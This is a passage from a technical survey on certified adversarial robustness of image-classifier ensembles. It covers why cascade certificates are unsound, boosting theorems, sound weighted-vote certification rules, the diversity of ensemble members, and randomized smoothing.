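An attacker gains nothing by attacking a member that already labels x as y, unless it is the last member. To make the cascade return another label through an earlier member, the attacker would need a point x′ in the ball where that member certifies some y′ ≠ y. But a sound certificate at x′ covers everything within ε of x′, including x, so the member would have to label x as y′, which contradicts its label of y. The last member is an exception because the cascade uses its label even without a certificate.

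For each member on the list, the attack looks for a point that all earlier members fail to certify, since otherwise the cascade would stop before reaching that member. That member must also certify the point or, if it is the last member, give the point a label other than y.

The search uses projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that best improves an objective and moves back to the edge of the ball whenever a step leaves it. Mangal and colleagues used 100 steps. Running the certifiers at every step would be slow, so they used a substitute based on the members' scores. If a model gives all the labels nearly equal scores, the input is probably close to a boundary and hard to certify, while if one score dominates, the input is probably far from any boundary. The attack therefore tries to make the earlier members' scores more equal and to raise the target's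 leading score.

On one MNIST cascade, the substitute cut the time for a batch of 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06 minutes. It also weakened the attack slightly, leaving the cascade with an ERA of 7.67%, compared with 4.93% when the attack used the real certifiers. The results below come from the faster version, so an attacker who used the real certifiers might do better.

### What the attack found

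Mangal and colleagues tested the attack on networks that Wong and colleagues had released, in 15 combinations of dataset, norm, radius and network size. The table shows six of these combinations. A false positive is an input that the cascade classified correctly and certified, but for which the attack found an adversarial example within the radius. "Exact" marks networks trained with exactly computed bounds instead of fast random estimates.

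| Dataset and radius | Network | Best single member's CRA | Cascade's claimed CRA | False positives among certified, correct inputs | Cascade's ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Small, exact | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 85.27% | 9.65% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | Small, exact | 43.52% | 75.58% | 44.72% | 43.46% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
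| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | ResNet | 51.65% | 58.65% | 3.41% | 56.68% |

The most striking result is in the top row, where the attack reduced accuracy to 11.17%, although the cascade's certificates implied that no attack within the radius could push it below 96.33%. In the published figures, removing the false positives from the 96.33% leaves 10.88% of the test set, and another 0.29% of the digits had correct labels without certificates. These add up to 11.17%, so the attack broke most of the certified digits and apparently none of the few that were correctly labelled without certificates.

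In all 15 combinations, the attack found false positives and the ERA was below the claimed CRA. Either result alone proves that the cascades' certificates were unsound in practice as well as in theory.

It is harder to tell whether cascading made the networks less robust. Mangal and colleagues write in their introduction that a cascade's ERA is "almost always lower" than the CRA of its best single member. In their table, however, it is lower in only 7 of the 15 combinations, all on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10, and one of those seven differences is just 0.06 percentage points.

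True robust accuracy is at least a sound CRA and at most an ERA. In these comparisons, a cascade whose ERA is below its best member's CRA is therefore certainly less robust than that member, but a higher ERA doesn't show that the cascade is more robust. For the large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the cascade's true robust accuracy could be 58%, which would be an improvement on 52.65%, or a stronger attack might show that it is at most 40%.

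Mangal and colleagues do not explain why MNIST fared so much worse. One possible reason is that its ℓ∞ radii are larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, they are 0.1 and 0.3, compared with about 0.008 and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. A larger radius gives the attacker more room to move an input to a point that the early members can no longer certify.

Mangal and colleagues could not run this test on the ResNet cascade, whose robust error of 36.4% is the best-known figure, because the released files contained only one of its networks. The theorem already means that the figure is not a guarantee, but these experiments don't show how far off it was.

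### Single networks have caught up

The original reason for building cascades has also weakened. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet cascade had a claimed CRA of 63.6% and an ordinary accuracy of 64.1%. *Certified Training* (2022) reports that a single network, which doesn't have a cascade's flaw, reached nearly the same CRA (62.8%) with a much higher ordinary accuracy (79.2%).

According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), early methods trained a network only on upper bounds, which made it easy to certify but inaccurate. The more successful recent methods combine those bounds with adversarial examples and lose less accuracy. De Palma first trains a "teacher" network to resist attacks, then trains a certifiable network to imitate the teacher's internal features. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez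 Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train the network to imitate the teacher's output scores instead. In a like-for-like comparison, this raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over imitating features.

De Palma still describes the ordinary accuracy of certifiable networks as far from ideal, so ensembles could help. But an engineer who wants more certificates should probably try a better single network before a cascade.

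### A valid theorem about cascades

*Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) gives a positive result for cascades. Under certain conditions, its algorithm, β-RoBoost, can use a training method whose models are robust on only a small share of inputs to build a cascade that is robust on most of them.

The algorithm needs a training method whose models meet two requirements. Each model must be locally robust at twice the intended radius on at least a fraction β of the inputs, which might be only 10%. It must also have a very low error rate ε′ on unaltered inputs. (Despite the symbol, ε′ is an error rate and has nothing to do with the radius ε.)

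Each member of the cascade answers at a point z only if it gives the same label to every point within ε of z. Otherwise it abstains. This rule amounts to a perfect certifier, which returns 1 exactly when the model is robust. In each round, the algorithm collects inputs on which an attacker could make every existing member abstain, and trains the next member on them. The finished cascade returns the answer of the first member that does not abstain.

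The doubled radius keeps an attacker from forcing a member to abstain. Suppose a member gives one label to everything within 2ε of x, and the attacker moves the input from x to z, a distance of at most ε. Every point within ε of z is within 2ε of x, so the member gives all of them the same label and answers at z. In the number-line example with B first, the input 6.5 was only 1.5 from B's boundary, less than twice the radius, so the attacker could move it to a point where B had no certificate.

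The guarantee concerns robust risk, the probability that an input drawn at random has some allowed change that makes the cascade wrong. After T rounds,

robust risk ≤ ε′/β + (1 − β)^T.

The second term covers inputs on which no member is robust at twice the radius. Each round removes at least a fraction β of the remaining inputs, so at most a fraction (1 − β)^T is left after T rounds.

The first term covers mistakes by members that answer. When a member answers at a point z within ε of x, it must give z the same label that it gives x, so it can be wrong at z only if it is also wrong at the unaltered x. In round t, that happens for at most a share ε′ of the remaining inputs, which make up at most (1 − β)^(t−1) of the total. Summing over all rounds gives at most ε′/β.

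Suppose β is 0.1 and the target robust risk is 0.1. Blum and colleagues set the number of rounds to ln(2/0.1)/0.1, which is about 30, and allow each member an error of 0.1 × 0.1/2 = 0.005. The first term of the bound is then 0.005/0.1 = 0.05 and the second is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, for a total of about 0.092. Members that are each robust on as little as a tenth of their inputs therefore combine into a cascade that withstands attack on more than 90% of inputs.

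This works only if the members are very accurate. An error rate of 0.5% is already hard to achieve on CIFAR-10, and each new member must achieve it on the inputs that all the earlier ones failed on. Wong and colleagues' single ResNet had an ordinary error of 31.7%. With that figure and a β of 0.1, the first term alone would be above 3, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Blum and colleagues show that a second layer of boosting relaxes the required error rate to β/6, or about 1.7% in this example, whatever the target.

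The theorem also assumes that the correct label never changes within the radius of any input that can occur, and that the certifiers are perfect. Perfect certifiers are computationally hard to build for neural networks. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability over the training data. In the example, β-RoBoost may need 1,200 times as many labelled examples as training one member does.

Blum and colleagues prove that the doubled radius is necessary in general when β is one half or less. They construct infinitely many pairs of points, with one point from each class and a third point midway between them. Only one point of each pair occurs as an unaltered input, and the midpoint should get the same label as that point. A method that labels each midpoint by tossing a coin makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs and is robust on about half of them. But a training set covers only finitely many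 pairs, so no algorithm can learn the right label for the other midpoints. If β is above one half, robustness at the ordinary radius is enough and older boosting methods work.

For neural networks, Blum and colleagues suggest training the first network to be robust at 2ε, then training the next network only on the examples where the first fails at that radius. Apart from the doubled radius, this is very close to what Wong and colleagues did. Blum and colleagues leave it to experiment whether existing training methods would keep making progress on the remaining examples.

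### How both results can be true

Mangal and colleagues cite Blum and colleagues' cascade as another example of the unsound design. This is a fair criticism of certificates, but it does not affect the theorem, which is about inputs drawn from a distribution and makes no claim about any particular input. A cascade with a robust risk of 9.2% may have adversarial examples for 9.2% of inputs, and the theorem does not identify which ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) repeats the proof and reaches the same kind of conclusion.

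This type of guarantee can help someone who handles a million photographs and can tolerate some errors, but it is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether to trust the answer for one photograph.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for cascades of language models. It tests each stage on its own set of questions and counts how often the stage accepts a wrong answer. The system goes into use only if every stage passes. This limits errors on questions like those in the test sets, but an attacker may write questions unlike those.

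The number line shows why the two results are compatible. At 4.8, where the cascade's certificate was false, A's label was gibbon and B's was panda, so one of them must have been wrong about the unaltered input. Blum and colleagues require members that are almost never wrong about unaltered inputs, so such disagreements are rare and can be counted in the theorem's error term. Wong and colleagues' members were less accurate, and they often disagreed.

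### A repair: agreement and abstention

If disagreement causes the trouble, a cascade can check for it. Neither paper states the following rule, but it follows from the argument that lets the cascade attack skip some members:

- Return the label of the first member that certifies the input, and abstain if no member does.
- Mark the answer as guaranteed only if all the members, including those that did not certify, give the input the same label.

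The guarantee is that no input within ε of x can get a different label from the cascade. To prove it, suppose that all the members label x as y and that the cascade returns y′ at some x′ within ε of x:

1. The cascade returns only certified labels, so some member certified y′ at x′.
2. That member's certifier is sound, so the member labels every point within ε of x′ as y′.
3. The point x is within ε of x′, so the member labels x as y′.
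4. Every member labels x as y, so y′ = y.

On the number line, this rule withholds the guarantee everywhere between 4 and 8, where A and B disagree, which removes all the false certificates. The rule is stricter than necessary, because with A first the cascade is robust from just above 6 to 8.

The guarantee is weaker than local robustness. An attacker can't change the label but may be able to make the cascade abstain. That may be acceptable if people review every abstention and the attacker can't overwhelm them. In a system that must always act immediately, an abstention may be as harmful as a wrong label.

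The proof depends on abstention. Suppose the cascade instead falls back on the last member's label, as in Mangal and colleagues' definition, and that A's boundary is now at 4.5 and B's at 4. At 3.4 both members return panda, and A certifies it. At 4.3 neither can certify its label, so the cascade returns B's label, gibbon. The cascade's label has changed within a distance of 0.9, even though the members agreed at 3.4.

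One could keep the fallback and also require the last member to certify x. The cascade would then be locally robust in the full sense, because the fallback label could not change either. But this version certifies only inputs that the last member could certify alone, which defeats the purpose of the cascade.

Full local robustness is also possible with abstention if some member is guaranteed to still certify its answer after the attacker changes the input. The Lipschitz certifiers described earlier have this property when they use one fixed limit K for all inputs. If |f(x)|/K is more than 2ε, then a move of at most ε changes f by at most K·ε, so the certified distance is still more than ε at the new point. The member therefore certifies everywhere in the ε-ball around x, and the cascade never abstains there. However, this requires one member to certify at twice the radius, and CRA falls quickly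 as the radius grows.

How many inputs the repaired cascade can guarantee depends on how often its members agree. Mangal and colleagues also took a majority vote among the members of cascades built from Wong and colleagues' released networks. For the small, exact MNIST networks at 0.1, the vote was right on only 61.68% of the digits. The vote is right whenever all the members agree on the correct label, so the repaired cascade would guarantee correct labels for at most 61.68% of the digits, while the best single member certifies 95.54%. The later networks were trained only on digits the earlier ones could not certify, and they are unreliable on ordinary digits.

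Members that each learn from the whole training set should agree more often. Mangal and colleagues trained three small CIFAR-10 networks this way at a radius of 2/255, with different random seeds. Their cascade had a claimed CRA of 55.49%, against 46.43% for the best single network. The repaired cascade would keep the part of that 55.49% on which all three networks predict the same label. The published tables do not show its size, but anyone with the three networks could measure it in one pass over the test set.

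With the repair, the cascade can no longer stop at the first certificate, which was one of its attractions. It has to query every member on every input to issue a guarantee. Adding even one poor model can also cancel the guarantee on inputs that all the others handle well. A weighted vote can tolerate some disagreement and still return a sound certificate.

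## Weighted votes with a sound certificate

Mangal and colleagues propose replacing the cascade with a vote in which every member takes part. Each member has a fixed voting weight (unrelated to the weights inside a neural network), and the voting weights add up to 1. The ensemble returns the label with the largest total voting weight. Deciding when to certify that label takes more care, because an attacker may be able to change some of the votes.

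### The rule

For an input x, let C(j) be the total weight of the members that return (j, 1), and let U be the total weight of the members that return the certificate 0, whatever their labels. If y is the winning label, the ensemble certifies it only when, for every other label j,

C(y) > U + C(j).

Suppose five members have a weight of 0.2 each. Three return (cat, 1), one returns (dog, 1) and one returns (cat, 0). Cat wins with 0.8 of the weight, of which 0.6 is certified. Dog could receive at most 0.4, with 0.2 from the member certified for dog and 0.2 from the uncertified member. Since 0.6 is greater than 0.4, the ensemble returns (cat, 1).

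Now suppose one of the three certified votes for cat becomes (cat, 0). Cat still wins with 0.8 of the weight, but its certified weight is only 0.4, which is less than the remaining 0.6, so the ensemble returns (cat, 0).

An uncertified vote for cat counts against cat because the certificate covers the whole ε-ball, and a member that returns (cat, 0) at x may return dog at another point in the ball.

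### Why the certificate is sound

Suppose every member's certifier is sound, the ensemble returns (y, 1) at x, and an attacker moves the input to some x′ within ε of x. Take any rival label j:

1. Every member that certified y at x still returns y at x′, so y has a weight of at least C(y) there.
2. Every member that certified j at x still returns j, which gives j a weight of C(j).
3. Every member that certified a third label still returns that label, so it adds nothing to j.
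4. The uncertified members may return anything at x′. At worst they all return j, which adds U.
5. So j has at most U + C(j) at x′, which is less than C(y). The same holds for every rival, so y wins at x′.

The proof assumes that the voting weights are the same at x and x′, which the definition of query access already requires. The ensemble remains sound however the weights are chosen, as long as they are chosen beforehand.

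The rule is also nearly as permissive as a sound rule can be. If C(y) is smaller than U + C(j), there are sound members that would give exactly these answers at x, but whose uncertified members would all switch to j at some point in the ball, so no rule that must be safe for every set of sound members can certify this case. The rule is stricter than necessary only when C(y) equals U + C(j) and y comes before j in the fixed order of labels that the ensemble uses to break ties. In that case y would survive the tie, but the rule still withholds the certificate.

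The number line from the previous section shows how a weighted vote differs from a cascade. Member A's boundary between panda and gibbon was at 4, member B's was at 8 and the radius was 1. We now add a member C with its boundary at 6 and give all three equal weights. At 4.8, where the cascade issued a false certificate, B and C certify panda and A returns gibbon without a certificate. The vote certifies panda, and this certificate is correct because the vote's label does not change until 6, which is more than 1 away. At 5.2, A certifies gibbon, B certifies panda and C returns panda without a certificate, so the vote certifies nothing.

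The rule makes the ensemble sound, but this vote certifies everything below 5 and above 7, the same as the middle member, C, certifies alone.

### A member with more than half the weight

If one member holds more than half the weight, the ensemble always returns that member's label. The rule is satisfied when that member certifies the label, because C(y) is then more than half, and fails when it doesn't, because U is then more than half. Voting weights of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 therefore have the same effect as 1, 0 and 0.

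A vote between two members can't help either, so an ensemble needs at least three to gain anything from voting. If the two weights differ, the vote always gives the heavier member's output. If the weights are equal, the vote certifies only the inputs that both members certify with the same label.

With three members there are essentially four votes to choose from: each member alone, and the vote in which any two members outweigh the third. The exact weights still matter when the members return three different labels. An engineer hardly needs an algorithm to find good weights, because they can measure all four options on held-out inputs and keep the best.

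The order in which the ensemble queries its members affects how many queries it needs but not the answer. As soon as members with more than half the weight have certified the same label, the remaining answers can't change the result, so the program can stop. With five equally weighted members, three queries are sometimes enough.

### How far a vote can raise CRA

Mangal and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which voting works well. There are 100 test inputs and three equal members, each with a CRA of 50%:

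| Inputs | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | correct, certified | – | correct, certified | correct, certified |
| 26 to 50 | correct, certified | correct, certified | – | correct, certified |
| 51 to 75 | – | correct, certified | correct, certified | correct, certified |
| 76 to 100 | – | – | – | – |

Two members out of three certify the right label on each of the first 75 inputs, so the vote has a CRA of 75%.

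No arrangement of three such members could do better, as a count of certificates shows. Take N members with equal votes, where N is odd, and let c be their average CRA on k test inputs. Between them they return c·N·k correct certificates. Where the other members are uncertified, the vote needs at least (N + 1)/2 correct certificates to certify an input. Dividing the supply by the need gives

CRA of the vote ≤ 2cN/(N + 1).

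The limit is 1.5c for three members, about 1.67c for five and 1.8c for nine, and it stays below 2c for any number of members. It also holds when the other members certify a wrong label, as long as they all certify the same one. The ensemble can certify a label with less than half the weight only if other members certify two or more different rival labels, which should be rare among accurate models.

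A certificate is wasted if it is the third on an input or the only one. In the example above, every certified input has exactly two, so none are wasted. In the worst arrangement of three members with a CRA of 50% each, all three certify the same quarter of the inputs and each certifies a different further quarter alone, so the vote's CRA is 25%.

An older literature on voting has mapped this range. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed every way in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 6 of 10 items. There are 28 patterns, and the majority vote's accuracy runs from 40% to 90%. They were studying ordinary accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same if "right" means "right and certified". Four of their patterns, read that way, are:

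| Inputs certified by all three | By exactly two | By exactly one | By none | CRA of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

The third row shows three identical members. The second and fourth rows show that the overlap between pairs of members doesn't determine the vote's result. In both rows, any two members share 4 certified inputs out of 10, yet one vote reaches 80% and the other 40%. The engineer therefore has to measure the vote itself.

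Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) later found, in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, that the improvement is greatest when every pair of members has the same negative dependence, meaning that each member tends to succeed where another fails. The first row of the table has this property. They also found that negative dependence generally helps, but that its relation to the vote's accuracy is not straightforward.

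If three equal members certify inputs independently of each other, with the rest uncertified, the vote's CRA is the chance that at least two succeed, which is 3c² − 2c³:

| Each member's CRA | CRA of three independent members' vote |
|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35.2% |

When independent members each have a CRA below 50%, their vote has a lower CRA than a single member, and adding members lowers it further. Five independent members at 40% would reach only 31.7%. Many certifiable networks are below 50%. Hu and colleagues' best ImageNet result was a CRA of 41.2%, and three independent networks at that level would together certify about 37%. When members have a low CRA, a vote helps only if their successes overlap roughly as in the first two rows of Kuncheva and colleagues' patterns, with many inputs certified by just enough members and few by only one.

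### What the experiments found

Mangal and colleagues first tried their rule on the networks that Wong and colleagues had released, in the same 15 combinations of dataset, radius and network in which they had attacked the cascades. In every combination, an equal vote had a CRA well below that of the best single network. With the small, exact MNIST networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the equal vote's CRA was 0.01%, or one of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 95.54% for the best single network. In the other 14 combinations, the equal vote's CRA was between about 5% and 27%.

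This happens because Wong and colleagues trained these networks for a cascade, which leaves few inputs that several of them certify. The small CIFAR-10 ensemble at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 has only two members, so its equal vote measures how often both certify the same input. The better network on its own certified the right label for 46.05% of the photographs, and both networks did so for only 11.47%.

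Mangal and colleagues then used an algorithm to learn the voting weights. In all 15 combinations it gave one network between 94.8% and 99.6% of the weight, so each vote gave the same result as that network. In 14 combinations that network was the best one. In the other, the small CIFAR-10 ensemble at 8/255, the second network got most of the weight, and the vote's CRA was 19.00%, compared with 20.58% for the best network.

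(One entry in the published results is probably a misprint. It gives the weighted vote of the small, exact MNIST networks an ordinary accuracy of 61.68%, which is impossible with a CRA of 95.54%. Since the first network held 99.6% of the weight, the true figure must be that network's accuracy, 98.96%.)

For a fairer test, Mangal and colleagues built ensembles of three networks that were each trained on the whole training set and differed only in the randomness of training. The table shows all eight combinations.

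| Dataset and radius | Network | Best single CRA | Equal vote's CRA | Learned vote's CRA | Largest learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Small, exact | 95.61% | 95.56% | 95.54% | 0.710 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | Small | 94.94% | 94.46% | 94.94% | 0.694 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Small | 56.21% | 55.24% | 56.21% | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Small | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Small | 21.04% | 20.44% | 21.04% | 0.871 |
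| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | Small, exact | 43.52% | 42.71% | 43.52% | 0.695 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | Small | 43.34% | 42.87% | 43.34% | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | Small | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% | 0.995 |

Equal votes came much closer to the best single network here, but none of the 46 sound votes across both sets of experiments had a higher CRA than its best member. The 46 votes were an equal one and a learned one for each of 23 combinations.

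Most of these networks are so similar that voting can gain almost nothing. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 members have a CRA of at most 21.04%. If they were independent, their vote would have a CRA of about 11%. It had 20.44%, so the three must certify nearly the same photographs, and this similarity keeps the vote's CRA from falling much lower.

There is more variety among the members at 2/255, but the equal vote does not benefit from it. The cascade of the same three networks had a claimed CRA of 55.49%, while the equal vote had 43.48%. Each photograph that counts towards the cascade's CRA but not the vote's has a correct certificate from exactly one member, so at least 12% of the test photographs are of this kind. The limit of 1.5c would allow members this good a CRA of up to about 70%, if their correct certificates were distributed over the photographs in the best way for the vote.

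Voting did raise ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the ensemble would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only that. At 2/255, ordinary accuracy rose from 60.86% for the single network with the best CRA to 62.79% for the equal vote. At the ℓ2 radius, it rose from 54.39% to 57.40%, even though CRA fell by nine percentage points.

### Why the learned weights chose a single member

Mangal and colleagues write that learning the weights ensures that the vote is no worse than the best single model. Their results contradict this in 4 of the 23 combinations, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the learned vote was also worse than the equally weighted one. The largest weight in every learned vote in the table is above 0.5, so each vote always matches the member with that weight, which in the four failures was not the best model.

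The algorithm works with a margin. For a training input whose correct label is y, the margin is

Δ = C(y) − U − (the largest C(j) among the other labels),

and the vote is both correct and certified when Δ is positive. Ideally the algorithm would maximise the number of training inputs with a positive margin. But a count changes in jumps, so it gives a gradient method no slope to follow. Mangal and colleagues therefore replace it with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the margin is zero. For negative margins they divide Δ by 100,000 first, which makes the curve almost flat, so a failed input scores very nearly 0.5 however badly it fails.

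The sigmoid was chosen partly to stop the algorithm from optimising for large margins on a few inputs. This works only if the curve levels off, which it hardly does within the available range. The voting weights add up to 1, so the margin can't exceed 1, where the sigmoid is only 0.73.

In the hypothetical example with three members at 50%, equal weights give each of the 75 certified inputs a margin of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and a score of 0.583. The other 25 score 0.5, so the average is 0.562. If one member has all the weight, its 50 certified inputs have a margin of 1 and score 0.731, while the other 50 score 0.5, for an average of 0.616. The published objective thus scores a single member with a CRA of 50% above a vote with a CRA of 75%. Even if the members had overlapped ideally, this method would probably not have found the better vote.

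A steeper curve would fix this. Multiplying positive margins by 20 before applying the sigmoid gives even a margin of 1/3 a score above 0.99, and the equal vote then wins in the example.

This still doesn't explain why the algorithm sometimes copied the wrong member, because among single members the objective favours the one with the highest CRA on the training data. Overfitting is one possible reason, and the flat part of the curve is another. If learning starts from equal weights, an input that only one member certifies has a negative margin and almost no influence. The algorithm then increases the weight of the member that most often agrees with another, which need not be the one that certifies the most. Once that member has more than half the weight, little shifts the weight to a different member.

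### Members trained for a vote

Mangal and colleagues concluded that ensemble members need a balance of diversity and similarity, and left finding training methods that produce this balance to future work. No work published since 2023 seems to have found such a method for networks that certify ordinary ℓ∞ or ℓ2 balls and vote after a single query. Several related methods show what might be possible.

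The closest work, *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022), is slightly older. It combines decision stumps, very simple models that each compare one feature of the input with a threshold. Each member of the ensemble is a group of stumps with an exact certificate. A method called RobAdaBoost adds members one at a time, training each on all the examples but with extra emphasis on those that the ensemble does not yet certify correctly. The members then take a weighted vote.

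Each member outputs the largest radius it can certify, not just a yes or no for a fixed radius. The program sorts the members from the largest certified radius to the smallest, adds up their weights until the total passes one half, and takes the radius of the last member added as the ensemble's radius. If three equally weighted members certify the same label at radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the first two hold two thirds of the weight, so the ensemble certifies 0.3.

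Compared with a single group of stumps trained without it, boosting raised CRA from 94.1% to 98.1% for telling a handwritten 1 from a 5 at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 (ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes). At an ℓ2 radius of 0.8, CRA rose from 91.6% to 96.3%. For telling a 2 from a 6, the corresponding gains were 0.2 percentage points and zero. Sound votes can therefore raise CRA in practice, but these are easy two-class tasks, and the members were already well above the 50% at which independent votes start to help.

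Unlike Wong and colleagues' procedure, RobAdaBoost keeps certified examples in the training set and only reduces their weight. Later members can still learn to certify them, which produces the overlap in certified examples that the vote requires. It is an open question whether the same change would work for neural networks on photographs.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, do train neural networks to differ. They train five members on images with different amounts of random noise and labels softened to different degrees. In one version of the vote, each member's weight is proportional to its certified accuracy. At their strongest noise setting, the ensemble had a CRA of 20% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, against 11% for a single network and 16% for an earlier weighted ensemble. But they obtained these certificates by smoothing the whole ensemble with many queries, so the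 results don't show whether the members' own certificates would overlap usefully. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also smooths a majority vote, and reports a modest increase in certified radius from an added training penalty.

Dividing the input among the members also limits how many votes an attacker can change. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) train each member on a separate set of features, with no overlap. Altering one feature, by any amount, can change at most one member's vote, so the members need no certificates of their own. Each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead over a rival by two. If 15 members vote for cat and 6 for dog, the attacker would have to alter at least five features to make dog win, so the ensemble can certify cat against changes to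 any four.

For CIFAR-10, the median guarantee was 13 pixels, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. The guarantee also covers tampering with the same features in the training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd improved the guarantee by adding a run-off. The first round picks the two leading labels, and in the second every member chooses between them, so members that first voted for other labels also help decide the result. The run-off needs the members' scores as well as their labels.

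This design gives no protection against the attacks in this section's other experiments, because an attacker who can shift every pixel by 2/255 can change every member's input at once.

### Asking for more than a yes or no

The rule assumes that all the uncertified members could switch to the same rival class, which is often too pessimistic. A member may be unable to certify "cat" because it might classify some neighbouring photograph as a fox, even though it could not classify any of them as a dog.

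Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, remove the same kind of pessimism for a different attack, in which the attacker changes labels in the training data. Each member trains on a separate part of that data. Earlier certificates assumed that a single changed label could turn a member's vote to any class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many changes each member needs for each class, then find the smallest combination of changes that alters the ensemble's answer. On CIFAR-10, 10 members with this information withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median, than 1,000 members without it.

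A similar refinement would work for altered inputs, although neither paper describes it. Suppose each member also lists the labels that it provably never returns within the ball. The ensemble can then certify y if, for every rival label j, C(y) is greater than the total weight of the members that have not ruled out j.

Suppose five equally weighted members all label x a cat. Two certify the label. The other three can each rule out every label except cat and one rival, which is dog for the third member, fox for the fourth and wolf for the fifth. The original rule counts all three uncertified votes against cat, so cat has 0.4 against 0.6 and gets no certificate. Under the refined rule, cat is safe because all three votes could change, but each to a different rival, so no rival can have more than 0.2 against cat's 0.4.

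Many certifiers that use bounds already have this information, because they check separately whether each rival's score could overtake the winner's. They return 0 if any rival's could, so a member would only have to report the separate results. The ensemble would no longer fit the formal definition of query access, which allows one label and one certificate per member, but it would still need only one query per member.

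An engineer can also try to improve the members' certificates before the vote. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification methods to one model and keeps the largest radius that any of them proves. This is sound, even though it resembles a cascade, because all the certificates are about the same model. It adds little computation, since the methods share the most computationally intensive step.

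### Allowing for a false certificate

The soundness proof assumes that every member's certifier is sound. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt this, from programming errors to dishonest vendors. An engineer can make the vote tolerate a few false certificates, but it will then certify fewer inputs.

When votes have equal weight, the lead is the number of certified votes for the winner, minus the uncertified votes, minus the certified votes for the strongest rival. If a certificate for the winner is false, that vote can move to a rival, which reduces the lead by two. The ensemble's certificate therefore still holds with f false member certificates if the lead is greater than 2f. If all five members certify cat, the lead is 5 and two of the certificates can be false. If four certify cat and one is uncertified, the lead is 3 and one can be false. If three certify cat, one certifies dog and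 one votes cat without a certificate, the lead is 1 and a single false certificate could invalidate the guarantee.

Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025), in *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, study a related quantity they call voting robustness, the number of members' answers that must change before the ensemble's answer does. They built ensembles that average the scores of five digit classifiers. Replacing one classifier with a network trained without three of the ten digits lowered accuracy by at most 0.16%. But no attacker caused the faulty member's mistakes, and an attacker would look for inputs where the other four members were already close to changing their answers.

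The allowance for false certificates covers a fixed number of faulty members, so it helps little if all the members have the same fault. Five networks with the same flawed certifier could all return false certificates at the same input. A vote is well suited to avoiding this because its members can use entirely different certification methods.

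## Obtaining certificates from models that do not supply them

A weighted vote counts certificates, but commercial services usually return only labels. An engineer can build a certificate for such a service from outside by sending it many altered copies of each photograph and counting the labels it returns. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the copies and protects against small changes spread over the whole photograph. Masking hides part of each copy and protects against an attacker who can change a few pixels, or one patch, by any amount.

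In both cases the certificate applies to the member combined with the counting procedure. The ensemble has to use the label with the highest count, because the service may label the original photograph differently, and that label has no guarantee.

### How noisy copies produce a certificate

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The guarantee applies to a smoothed version of a member f. For an input x, the smoothed member returns the label that f gives most often to copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value. When colour values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 is very heavy noise.

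Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies a panda, and p is more than half. The smoothed member then returns panda everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. The proof goes as follows:

1. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap.
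2. Some copies now land where f may give another label. Among all the models that give panda a share of p at x, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move.
3. For that model, panda's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).
4. This is still more than half as long as d is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

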